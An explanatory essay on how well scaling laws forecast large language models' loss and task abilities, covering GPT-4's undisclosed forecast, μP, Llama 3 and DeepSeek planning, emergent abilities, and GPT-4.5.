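OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, training compute, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. It also left out most of what an outsider would need to evaluate the forecasts:

- **The constants.** Without a, b and c, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the loss of the next model.
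- **The absolute compute.** The charts set GPT-4's compute to 1, so readers cannot convert the horizontal axis into operations or dollars.
- **Error bars.** OpenAI called the loss forecast highly accurate but gave neither a range for the prediction nor a numerical error.
- **Failed forecasts.** OpenAI wrote that it could predict "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance, without listing the predictions that it tried and abandoned.

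Even if the forecast had been published with error bars, they might have been misleading. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* that standard confidence intervals are too narrow when researchers extend a scaling law beyond its data. The usual calculation assumes that the formula is correct, and that assumption is doubtful in a long extrapolation.

### Two curves through the same runs

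An invented example shows how much can go wrong over a distance like GPT-4's. Set the large run's compute to 1, and suppose that a laboratory has trained small models with between 10^(−8) and 10^(−4) of that compute. Two formulas describe their losses about equally well:

| Compute | 1 + 0.5C^(−0.10) | 1.225C^(−0.0663) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−8) | 4.155 | 4.155 |
| 10^(−7) | 3.506 | 3.566 |
| 10^(−6) | 2.991 | 3.062 |
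| 10^(−5) | 2.581 | 2.628 |
| 10^(−4) | 2.256 | 2.256 |
| 1 | 1.500 | 1.225 |

Across the small runs, the two curves are never much more than 2 percent apart. At full size, the formula with a floor gives a loss of 1.50 nats and the one without gives about 1.22. If the formula without a floor were right, a run with a twentieth of the compute would reach 1.50, so the choice of formula could decide whether the full run is worth paying for.

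The two curves differ by at most 0.07 nats across the small runs. That is more than three times the random variation of about 0.02 nats that OpenAI estimated in 2020, so careful measurements could tell the curves apart. The laboratory could also train one more model with a hundredth of the full compute. The formulas give losses of 1.79 and 1.66 nats for that model, but training it would take 100 times as much compute as the largest small run. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends a similar precaution: leaving some pilot runs out of the fit and checking whether the curve predicts them. It also explains that long extrapolations are less reliable because the effect of an error in the exponent grows with every tenfold increase in compute, and because the estimates of the floor and slope depend on each other.

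A fit can also fail because the runs are too similar. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, examined studies that train every model at the same ratio k of tokens to parameters, so that D = kN. If the exponents for parameters and tokens are equal, the formula that DeepMind used for Chinchilla becomes

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

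The runs then determine only the sum in brackets, not A and B separately. The curve may still work at that ratio, but it is unreliable for a model trained at a different one. *Predictable Scale* (2025) takes a more expensive approach, training about 1,000 small models with varying N and D and fitting a formula with an extra term for the interaction between the two.

These difficulties make GPT-4's forecast more impressive. Two reasonable formulas can differ by nearly 20 percent when extrapolated over a factor of 10,000, so a close prediction is unlikely to be luck alone, unless OpenAI made many predictions and reported only the best.

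### Keeping the recipe the same

Even with the right formula, the forecast can be wrong, because it assumes that the lab trains the large model as well as it trained the small ones. In the example, an error of 0.05 nats in the middle of the small runs could make one formula look like the other. A bad setting for the large run would put its loss above either curve.

The learning rate is the most important of these settings. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) found that the best learning rate for a simple image classifier changed roughly tenfold as the network widened from 256 to 8,192 units. The best rate for the narrowest network worked very badly on the widest.

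They explain the reason with a toy network, which has one input x, n hidden units and one output:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ)x

In the standard set-up, each u starts with a typical size of 1 and each v with a typical size of 1/√n, all with random signs. The products uv mostly cancel, so their sum is about 1 whatever the width n. With a learning rate of 1, the first update adds θu to each v and θv to each u, where θ depends on the network's error. The sum now includes the term θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²), which is about θn because squares are never negative and so can't cancel. The same learning rate therefore has 32 times as much effect at a width of 8,192 as at 256.

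The remedy, the maximal update parametrization (μP), adjusts each layer's starting values and learning rates differently as the network grows. In the toy network, each v starts at about 1/n. The learning rate is 1/n for the v's and n for the u's, which keeps the effect of an update about the same at every width. In a Transformer trained with Adam, a common optimizer, the learning rates of the hidden and output layers fall in proportion to 1/width, while the rate for the embedding table stays the same. If that rate fell too, the embeddings of a very wide model would hardly learn.

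With μP, researchers can search for good settings on a small model and copy them to a large one. Yang and colleagues tested this on the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They reduced its width from 4,096 to 256, leaving about 40 million parameters, and tried many combinations of settings on this small model. The search took 7 percent as much compute as training the large model. With the copied settings, the large model reached a loss of 1.98 nats, compared with 2.03 when they retrained it with OpenAI's settings.

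That difference is equivalent to using about 1.7 times the compute, judging by the slope of GPT-3's curve. This is consistent with the μP model's results on a range of tests, where it did about as well as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which took nearly twice as much compute. But some of the gain may have come from two other differences between the models. The retrained model used a different method of tracking token positions, by mistake, and the μP model used more precise arithmetic because its training had kept breaking down.

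In another experiment, Yang and colleagues trained networks in the standard way with a small learning rate. Wider networks did better up to a point, but the pattern failed at a width of 2,048. A laboratory that had stopped measuring at 1,024 would have seen a smooth trend and wrongly predicted that it would continue. With μP, they increased the width of a GPT-3-style model from 256 to 32,768 without changing the settings, and the wider models matched or beat the narrower ones at almost every point in training.

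The theory behind μP covers only width. Yang and colleagues found by experiment that settings usually also transfer across different depths, batch sizes and training lengths, but those that prevent memorisation, such as weight decay, do not transfer reliably. They also could not explain why the method is so useful. It requires a small model that is large enough to share its best settings with the large one but still has a much higher loss, since otherwise nobody would need the large model.

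OpenAI has not said whether GPT-4 used μP. Its GPT-4 report includes the μP paper in its references, and the model's credits list five of that paper's authors under optimization and architecture. OpenAI therefore had the expertise to use μP, but it could have kept its recipe consistent with another method.

### How Meta and DeepSeek planned their models

Other developers have published more of their planning. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the company chose the size of its largest model, which it trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta set the compute budget first, then used scaling laws to divide it between model size and training data, as OpenAI apparently had with GPT-3.

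Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 operations. It found the best split at each budget with DeepMind's parabola method, then fitted a power law for the best number of training tokens:

D = 0.29 × C^0.53

Meta extrapolated its fit 3,800-fold to the full compute budget and got an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. It trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta accepted the small difference because its measured loss curves became flatter around their minimum as the budget grew, so a slightly wrong split between parameters and tokens would raise the loss very little.

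The printed constants do not reproduce this recommendation. They give about 10.5 trillion tokens, which would leave enough compute for a model with about 600 billion parameters. Meta presumably used more digits than it printed, since an exponent of 0.538 instead of 0.53 gives its figure. At this scale, that small difference raises the recommended number of tokens by more than half.

Meta also forecast the model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It first used the small models to predict the loss on the correct answers from compute. It then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a score. The fit included the older Llama 2 models because the small ones did not score high enough to show the whole curve. Meta reports that the forecast was only slightly too low, but it gives no numerical error and shows only this benchmark.

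Meta used a lower peak learning rate for its largest model (8 × 10^(−5)) than for its small runs (between 2 × 10^(−4) and 4 × 10^(−4)). It also chose an ordinary Transformer over a mixture-of-experts design, which it considered less stable. Dividing a model among thousands of chips can introduce errors. Meta's engineers found several numerical problems by comparing the training loss under different ways of dividing the work, and switched to more precise arithmetic for adding up the updates.

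DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used formulas to set the learning rate and batch size as well as the split. According to *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), DeepSeek tested about ten combinations of model size and data at each of eight budgets, from 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 operations. It fitted these laws:

| Quantity | Fitted law | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
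| Batch size | 0.2920 × C^0.3271 | 2.1 times as large |
| Learning rate | 0.3118 × C^(−0.1250) | 25 percent lower |
| Operations per token (M) | 0.1715 × C^0.5243 | 3.3 times as many |
| Training tokens (D) | 5.8316 × C^0.4757 | 3.0 times as many |

DeepSeek measured model size by M, the number of operations needed per training token, so that C = M × D exactly. This avoids some of the problems with parameter counts that distorted OpenAI's 2020 recipe. *The DeepSeek Series* says the scaling laws helped the company predict how models with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters would train on 2 trillion tokens.

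The 67-billion-parameter model took about 8 × 10^23 operations by the 6ND rule, some 2,700 times the largest compute budget in the fit. The optimum for that much compute under DeepSeek's scaling laws is roughly 97 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. So DeepSeek, like OpenAI with GPT-3, trained a smaller model on more text than its own curve's optimum, perhaps to save on running costs.

Formulas for learning rate and batch size can be useful without being exact. *ArchSpace* (2026) recommends starting a search from the predicted values, then choosing the final settings by measured loss.

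### Forecasts with published errors

Fitting past runs closely is easier than forecasting new ones well. The formulas in *ArchSpace* match the runs used to fit them to within about 0.25 percent on average, but the two curves in the invented example also agreed closely over the small runs. A better test is to settle on the formula before training the larger models.

*Predict before you train* (2026) reports such a test in particle physics, using models trained on records of a billion jets, or sprays of particles from collisions. The researchers fitted a scaling law to runs of up to 3 × 10^18 operations, then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much compute. The predicted losses were off by 0.26 percent on average and 0.66 percent at worst.

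The most complete public example of such a forecast for a language model comes from Marin, which develops models in the open. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a series of models, the last of which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on about 628 billion tokens with 10^23 operations. Marin registered a forecast of that model's final loss in advance, based on runs that used at most about a three-hundredth of the compute. The forecast was within 0.2 percent of the result. On a curve as flat as GPT-3's, an error of that size is equivalent to only about 4 percent of the compute.

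Marin designed its recipe for this kind of forecast. The recipe lowers the learning rate for longer runs, in proportion to (2.5 billion / D)^0.3, where D is the number of training tokens. For the largest model, this cuts the rate to about a fifth of its value at 2.5 billion tokens. The optimizer also keeps the overall size of each layer's parameters constant, so the recipe doesn't need weight decay, a setting that μP does not reliably transfer. Marin has published the models, the code and the data behind its charts, so outsiders can check the forecast.

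In spring 2026 the team tried again with a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 before the launch and that the finished model had a lower loss, which is a better result than predicted but still a forecasting error.

| Forecast | Target's compute relative to the largest run in the fit | Published result |
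|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss | At least 10,000 times | "High accuracy", shown on a chart |
| GPT-4, HumanEval | At least 1,000 times | Accurate for most groups, too high for the easiest |
| Llama 3, ARC Challenge | 3,800 times | Slightly too low |
| Delphi, loss | About 300 times | Within 0.2 percent |
| Particle physics, loss | Up to 113 times | Within 0.66 percent |

The forecasts with reported numerical errors extrapolated the least, and the runs they predicted were small by the standards of commercial AI. Delphi's largest run used about a third of GPT-3's compute and less than 1 percent of Llama 3's. Marin's results make OpenAI's claim more believable because they show that a consistent recipe can produce very accurate forecasts. But an investor considering a run hundreds of times larger still has to rely mostly on evidence from the developer seeking the investment.

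## Whether lower loss brings useful abilities

Most of the forecasts that developers have publicly checked were of loss. The fourth step of the investment argument is that lower loss makes a model better at things people want done. In their 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues listed this as a question still to investigate, and warned that a smooth curve could hide abrupt changes in what models can do. They compared it to economic growth, where total output rises smoothly but doesn't show which inventions produced the growth.

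The loss can hide such changes because it averages over every kind of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving all ten digits equal probability (2.3 nats per token) to predicting the right one with certainty (0 nats). Its average loss falls by 0.000023 nats, about a thousandth of the random variation between two training runs. Anyone using the model for sums would notice the improvement at once, but it would not be visible on the loss curve.

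### GPT-3's results on tasks

GPT-3 provided the first large test. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues gave the same tasks to all eight of their models, mostly by few-shot prompting, in which the model reads some solved examples, typically 10 to 100, and then must complete a new one without further training. Average accuracy over 42 standard benchmarks rose steadily with model size, although they cautioned against treating this average as a rigorous measure.

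Performance on many individual tasks also improved smoothly with model size. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the largest model scored 71.2 percent, compared with 68 percent for an earlier system that could look up documents. Translation improved with size in all six directions tested. Brown and colleagues also asked people to distinguish news articles written by the models from those written by humans. People were right 76 percent of the time with the smallest model and 52 percent with the largest, when guessing would give 50 percent.

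Arithmetic was different:

| Task | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | About 50% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | Under 10% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | Under 10% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | Under 10% | 25 to 26% |
| Two-digit multiplication | Under 10% | 29.2% |

GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. Only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit addition problems appeared in the training text, and its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1. The fitted loss falls only from 1.97 nats for the smaller model to 1.73 for GPT-3. One could not have predicted from that drop that answers to three-digit sums would go from mostly wrong to mostly right.

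Scale had brought little improvement on some tests of language inference. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Every model except the largest scored about 33 percent, almost exactly what guessing would give, and the largest did clearly better only on the third of the test's three rounds. WiC tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent, no better than guessing, and rewording the question did not help.

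Early readers disagreed about whether the few-shot results showed a trend. Sceptics accepted that the average score rose with model size, but pointed out that scores on some tasks, such as WiC, had levelled off well below those of smaller models trained specifically for the task, and that scores on others were too noisy to interpret. Defenders saw sudden rises at the largest size and expected more of them on tasks where scores were still flat, but the sceptics replied that those rises were noise.

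Noise is a reasonable explanation for results on tests with few questions, but it cannot explain the arithmetic results, because each score came from 2,000 problems and chance would change it by only about one percentage point. On ANLI's third round, which has 1,500 questions, Brown and colleagues estimated the random variation at 1.2 points, and GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best published score.

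### Emergent abilities

Brown and colleagues had suggested that GPT-3 might have failed on WiC because it reads text only from left to right. Two years later, Google trained PaLM, another left-to-right model, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute. PaLM scored above chance on WiC, which showed that the left-to-right design alone does not keep a model at chance.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On a graph, the score stays near chance over a wide range of compute and then climbs:

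| Ability | Model family | Compute of the first model to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| WiC | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

These thresholds are rough. The largest GPT-3 model used 14 times as much compute as the second largest, so an ability that first appears in the largest could have emerged anywhere between the two. The threshold for an ability can also change. Wei and colleagues report that training models to follow written instructions hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. They add that another team soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different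 design. Better training data can also lower the threshold.

Emergence gives a laboratory some encouragement to build a larger model, because the larger model may succeed at a task that a smaller one fails. But it does not help the laboratory forecast whether that will happen. Anyone who extended GPT-3's line for WiC would have predicted 50 percent for PaLM, which scored higher.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

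Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. If the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, the probability of getting one token right, exp(−loss), rises smoothly too. But many tests give credit only if the whole answer matches. If the answer has L tokens and errors are independent, the chance of a full match is the per-token probability raised to the power L.

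For a ten-token answer:

| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95 on ten-token answers, the loss on those tokens falls from 0.22 to 0.05 nats, the average number of wrong tokens per answer falls from 2 to 0.5, and the share of fully correct answers rises from 11 to 60 percent. A small test can make this rise look even sharper, because a model that gets 0.1 percent of answers right has a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions and so appearing unable to do the task.

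Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four publicly available models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted only exact answers as correct, they saw the familiar jump. They then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to give the right answer, and the improvement was smooth. When they tested the models on many more problems, even the smallest gave exact answers more often than chance.

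The 2023 paper "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, the collection of tasks DeepMind used to compare Chinchilla with Gopher, appeared under two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other was a multiple-choice mark that gives full credit or none. For Google's LaMDA models, the sudden jumps in performance disappeared when the researchers replaced the multiple-choice mark with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The researchers also produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

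This explains why many jumps are sudden, but the underlying improvement can still be large. If three-digit addition requires getting three independent digits right, GPT-3's rise from under 10 percent to 80 percent means that its accuracy per digit went from less than 46 percent to about 93 percent. That is a big gain under any scoring rule, although it may have come gradually, since the larger model used 14 times the compute of the smaller one.

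### What the reply leaves standing

People who pay for answers usually need the whole answer to be right. If the correct sum is 4,237 and the model gives 9,237, three of the four digits are right, but the answer is off by 5,000. Edit distance scores it as nearly correct, while an accountant would consider it wrong. The strict rule, which counts only fully correct answers, is therefore often the right way to judge whether a model is useful, and under that rule the jump is real.

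The same arithmetic strengthens the case for scaling when answers are long. If an answer has 100 tokens, raising accuracy per token from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the share of fully correct answers from 37 to 90 percent, while loss falls by only 0.009 nats per token. A small drop in loss late in the curve could therefore matter more to users than a large drop near the start. The calculation assumes that one wrong token ruins the answer, which overstates the effect for a model that can notice and correct its mistakes.

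The work of Schaeffer and colleagues also suggests a way to forecast abilities. If a smooth measure improves while the strict score is still near zero, a laboratory can extrapolate the smooth measure and convert the result into a strict score. Wei and colleagues had already found, on six BIG-bench tasks, that the loss on the right answers improved in small models whose scores were still at chance. But they could not tell from this at what model size the scores would start to rise.

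Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in each language, models of every size scored at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then began to improve.

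For the two exams, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. This measure has no built-in threshold, yet it also stayed flat until loss fell to about 2.2 nats. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve earlier, but they warn that this need not reflect any progress on the task. A model that puts all its probability on one of four options at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, even though neither does better than chance at picking the correct option.

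*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training the same kind of model repeatedly with different random seeds. On tasks with sudden breakthroughs, the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned the task and those that had not. The clusters remained under a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer. A laboratory that can afford only one large run might therefore miss an ability through bad luck, even if its forecast of the average was right. Quanta Magazine also reported that other scientists did not think the work on scoring rules had fully explained away emergence.

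### From loss to scores in two steps

Du and colleagues' results also support the investment argument. When trained on the same text, models with the same loss got the same scores, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly. This suggests that forecasters could predict loss from compute, then predict scores from loss.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tested the method on 104 models trained on three collections of web text. For the second step they used the formula

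error = ε − k × exp(−γ × loss)

where the error is the share of wrong answers, averaged over 17 tasks, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. As the loss falls, the exponential grows and the error drops. They fitted the first step, from compute to loss, to five small runs with models of up to 411 million parameters. For the second step, from loss to error, they added a run with 1.4 billion parameters. They then predicted the error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took about 20 times as much compute as the six runs together.

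The table gives each miss as a percentage of the true error rate, so predicting 40 percent wrong answers when the model gets 50 percent wrong is a miss of 20 percent.

| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy (science questions) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | HellaSwag (endings for everyday situations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
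| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 17% | 82% |

The forecasts of average performance across tasks were excellent, but the forecasts for single tasks were often useless, probably because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. A buyer who wants a model for one purpose cares about the forecast for that task.

The accuracy of the predicted average also depended heavily on two choices. Gadre and colleagues began with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which a model with 154 million parameters had scored at least 10 points above chance. This removed most of the tasks on which performance might still jump, though they report that adding tasks near chance, such as MMLU, did not overturn their results. When they left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second step, the prediction error on RedPajama grew from 0.05 percent to 10.6 percent. That model used about a twenty-fourth of the target's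 compute, whereas OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4 used no run with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A trial run with a twenty-fourth of a frontier model's compute would itself be a major expense.

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues forecast performance on individual tasks. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), they train a "ladder" of small models with about 1 percent of the target model's compute. They use the ladder to predict the loss on each task's correct answers, instead of the loss on general text, and convert that into accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Meta's benchmark forecast for Llama 3 worked in much the same way. Predicting loss separately for each task addresses the problem with averaging, because the loss on arithmetic answers is not averaged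 with the loss on a trillion other tokens.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a test of the task-by-task approach on CORE, a suite of 22 tasks. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy for each of 17 tasks, averaged the predictions and rescaled the result to cover the full suite. They predicted a score of 0.3837, and the model scored 0.3865, with a margin of 0.0015. The result is encouraging but provides little evidence about frontier runs, because training the model took 1.2 × 10^21 operations, less than half a percent of GPT-3's compute.

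Even the loss on the correct answer does not determine a model's multiple-choice score. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30. It answers correctly if the three wrong options get 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, but wrongly if one of them gets 0.40. The loss on the correct option is 1.20 nats in both cases. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Schaeffer and other researchers attributed the difficulty of predicting capabilities to this step of picking the single most probable option in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024).

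Some researchers predict accuracy directly from training compute, without using loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work by Krajewski and colleagues in which accuracy followed a simple power law in training compute under controlled conditions, with the same recipe for every model. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, such direct fits work once a model performs above chance on the task.

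### Capability factors across model families

All these methods require a laboratory to train its own series of models. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed using models that other developers had already trained. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so a few hidden factors calculated from its scores can summarise its general ability. Model families differ in how much compute they need to reach a given level of these factors, but models at the same level should score roughly the same on a new task, whatever their family. A forecaster can therefore fit one curve to many families and cover a wide range of abilities without paying to train any models.

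The saving comes with less control, because the models differ in training text, design and date. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* describes how developers increasingly train models on material that resembles the tests. This can make scores look more predictable from compute than they are, and newer models have had more of this training than older ones. The method is better suited to an investor comparing developers from outside than to a laboratory deciding how large to make its next training run.

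### An outsider's forecast for GPT-4

In February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, *GPT-4 Predictions* used public information to forecast its score on MMLU. The author guessed that GPT-4 would have 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, and put these numbers into DeepMind's formula, which gave a loss of 1.873. The next step was to draw a straight line through the calculated losses and MMLU scores of five earlier models:

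| Model | Calculated loss | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2.134 | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 | 2.002 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 1.993 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 1.934 | 67.6% |
| PaLM | 1.924 | 69.3% |
| GPT-4 (forecast) | 1.873 | 78.9% |

GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. The forecast of 78.9 percent was only 7.5 points too low, and it was right that GPT-4 would beat the record of 75.2 percent. It looks worse when measured by mistakes, because it implied that GPT-4 would get 21.1 percent of the questions wrong, and the true figure was 13.6 percent. Near the top of a scale, comparing error rates is often more relevant, because a user has to find and fix the mistakes.

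Much of the error may come from the guess about compute. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 took about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly four times what the author had expected. With that much compute and 20 training tokens per parameter, the same formula and line give about 87 percent.

However, such close agreement is partly luck. GPT-3 and Gopher have almost the same calculated loss, but their scores differ by 16 points, and the line misses GPT-3's score by about 9 points. The formula accounts for the amount of training text but not its content, and Gopher was trained on different text. The straight line also cannot continue for long, because it reaches 100 percent at a loss of 1.77, above the formula's minimum of 1.69.

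### How often scores follow a predictable line

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had started with. They checked whether each task's score, plotted against loss, followed a straight line after a standard transformation. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, did. On the other 28, as models got larger, scores fell, rose and then fell, were noisy, showed no trend, or jumped.

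The choice of text for measuring the loss also mattered. When the researchers measured it on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same line on HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed far better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, switching from C4 to code reversed which training text looked better. A laboratory that used such plots to choose its training data could therefore choose wrongly because of the text it used to measure the loss.

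Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks that a second project had also used. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, gave a clean line in one project and an irregular one in the other, where the questions had fewer answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project, but only because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

That last example is a reason not to treat 39 percent as the share of abilities a frontier laboratory could forecast. The models were small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and many of the tasks were too hard for them. Some of the flat lines could be the early part of a curve that rises later, as with WiC. Jumps also count as failures, even though they are improvements. Lourie and colleagues limit the finding to current practice and expect that better techniques may help. But a developer forecasting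 from small models has the same kind of evidence and cannot tell in advance which flat lines will rise.

Later research partly explains the irregularities. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stays the same, even when model size, design, training settings and the way software splits text into tokens change. This fits with Du and colleagues' findings and with the gap between GPT-3 and Gopher. The result supports the fourth step for a laboratory that keeps its data fixed, but laboratories usually improve their data between model generations.

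Other work replaces the simple formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging the loss discards information and that no single formula suits every task, so its method trains a neural network to predict scores from the losses on individual tokens and the scores so far. Across 66 tasks, it beat the usual S-shaped fits by 44 percent on average. However, it needs data from the first part of the run it is forecasting, as does a test in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* that predicts accuracy after 1.4 million training steps from the first 80,000. A laboratory can use such methods to decide whether to continue a run, but by then it has already committed much of the money.

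### What a laboratory can forecast before training

The safest forecast of a large model's ability is its average performance across many tasks that small models trained on the same data can already do to some extent. Forecasts for one such task are less certain. A laboratory can improve them by tracking the loss on the correct answers, using tests with thousands of questions, and including at least one fairly large trial run. Even OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 left out the hardest problems.

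When every small model is guessing on a task, the evidence so far gives no reliable way to predict when, or whether, scores will rise. Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2 nats applies to their own text and tokens, and they found it only by training models that crossed it. Twenty-eight of their smaller models, trained on up to 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four of the harder sets of tasks. A laboratory with only those models would have had no sign that models with lower loss could do better on exam questions and school mathematics.

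A laboratory also cannot forecast scores on tests that nobody has thought to run. Amodei, for example, was surprised that GPT-3 could write Python. Wei and colleagues note that developers probably do not know all the tasks a model can do when given a few examples, because nobody chose those tasks as training goals.

The finished product also differs from the model in the forecast. After the main training run, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* notes that this can change scores substantially without any change in the compute of the main run. Gadre and colleagues say their method leaves out this later training, as well as how well a model serves people in everyday use. A developer can therefore improve a product without using more compute in the main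 run, and some of the gains that customers notice in a new model may not come from its larger training run.

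## Whether the curves held beyond GPT-4

In November 2024, twenty months after OpenAI released GPT-4, several news organisations reported that the next round of larger models was disappointing the companies building them. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* collects their reports. The Information reported that Altman had told staff in May he expected Orion, the model OpenAI was training to follow GPT-4, to be significantly better than the previous flagship. Employees who had tried Orion said the improvement was far smaller than that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that it might be no better at coding. Bloomberg reported that a forthcoming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic's schedule for Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped.

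These accounts are hard to interpret because none of them gives Orion's loss, and employees' impressions of the model fit two explanations. The loss may have been higher than forecast, either because the curve had bent or because OpenAI had trained the model badly. Or the loss may have matched the forecast, in which case the curve held but the lower loss was less useful than OpenAI had hoped.

The curve also predicted a smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, which on GPT-3's curve lowers the loss by about 18 percent. OpenAI was aiming for another tenfold increase, which would lower it by 10.5 percent. GPT-4 had also gained from later training to follow instructions, which the original GPT-3 lacked.

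According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, anonymous staff also said that Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training and then improved much less than they had expected. This is less bad than it sounds. A quarter of a run with ten times GPT-4's compute is 2.5 times GPT-4's compute, but the learning rate is usually still high at that stage, so a rough tie with GPT-4 is unsurprising. The rest of the run would quadruple the compute but lower the loss by only about 6 percent.

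### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls it "our largest and best model for chat yet", but OpenAI's public statements were vague about its size and compute, as the GPT-4 report had been. In a recorded discussion that *GPT 4.5* quotes, staff said they had aimed for "another 10x jump" and that each whole number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold increase, so half a step would be tenfold. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, counted efficiency improvements together with compute when he explained the name, so the number of operations may have grown less than tenfold.

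When asked on GPT-4.5's launch day whether the returns from scale were tailing off, Chen told Kantrowitz (2025), in *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn’t Dead*, "No, we are seeing the same returns." He said that OpenAI had projected the model's performance from all its earlier models, and that GPT-4.5 matched the projection. In the later discussion, a team member described predictable test loss as a defining characteristic of the GPT series.

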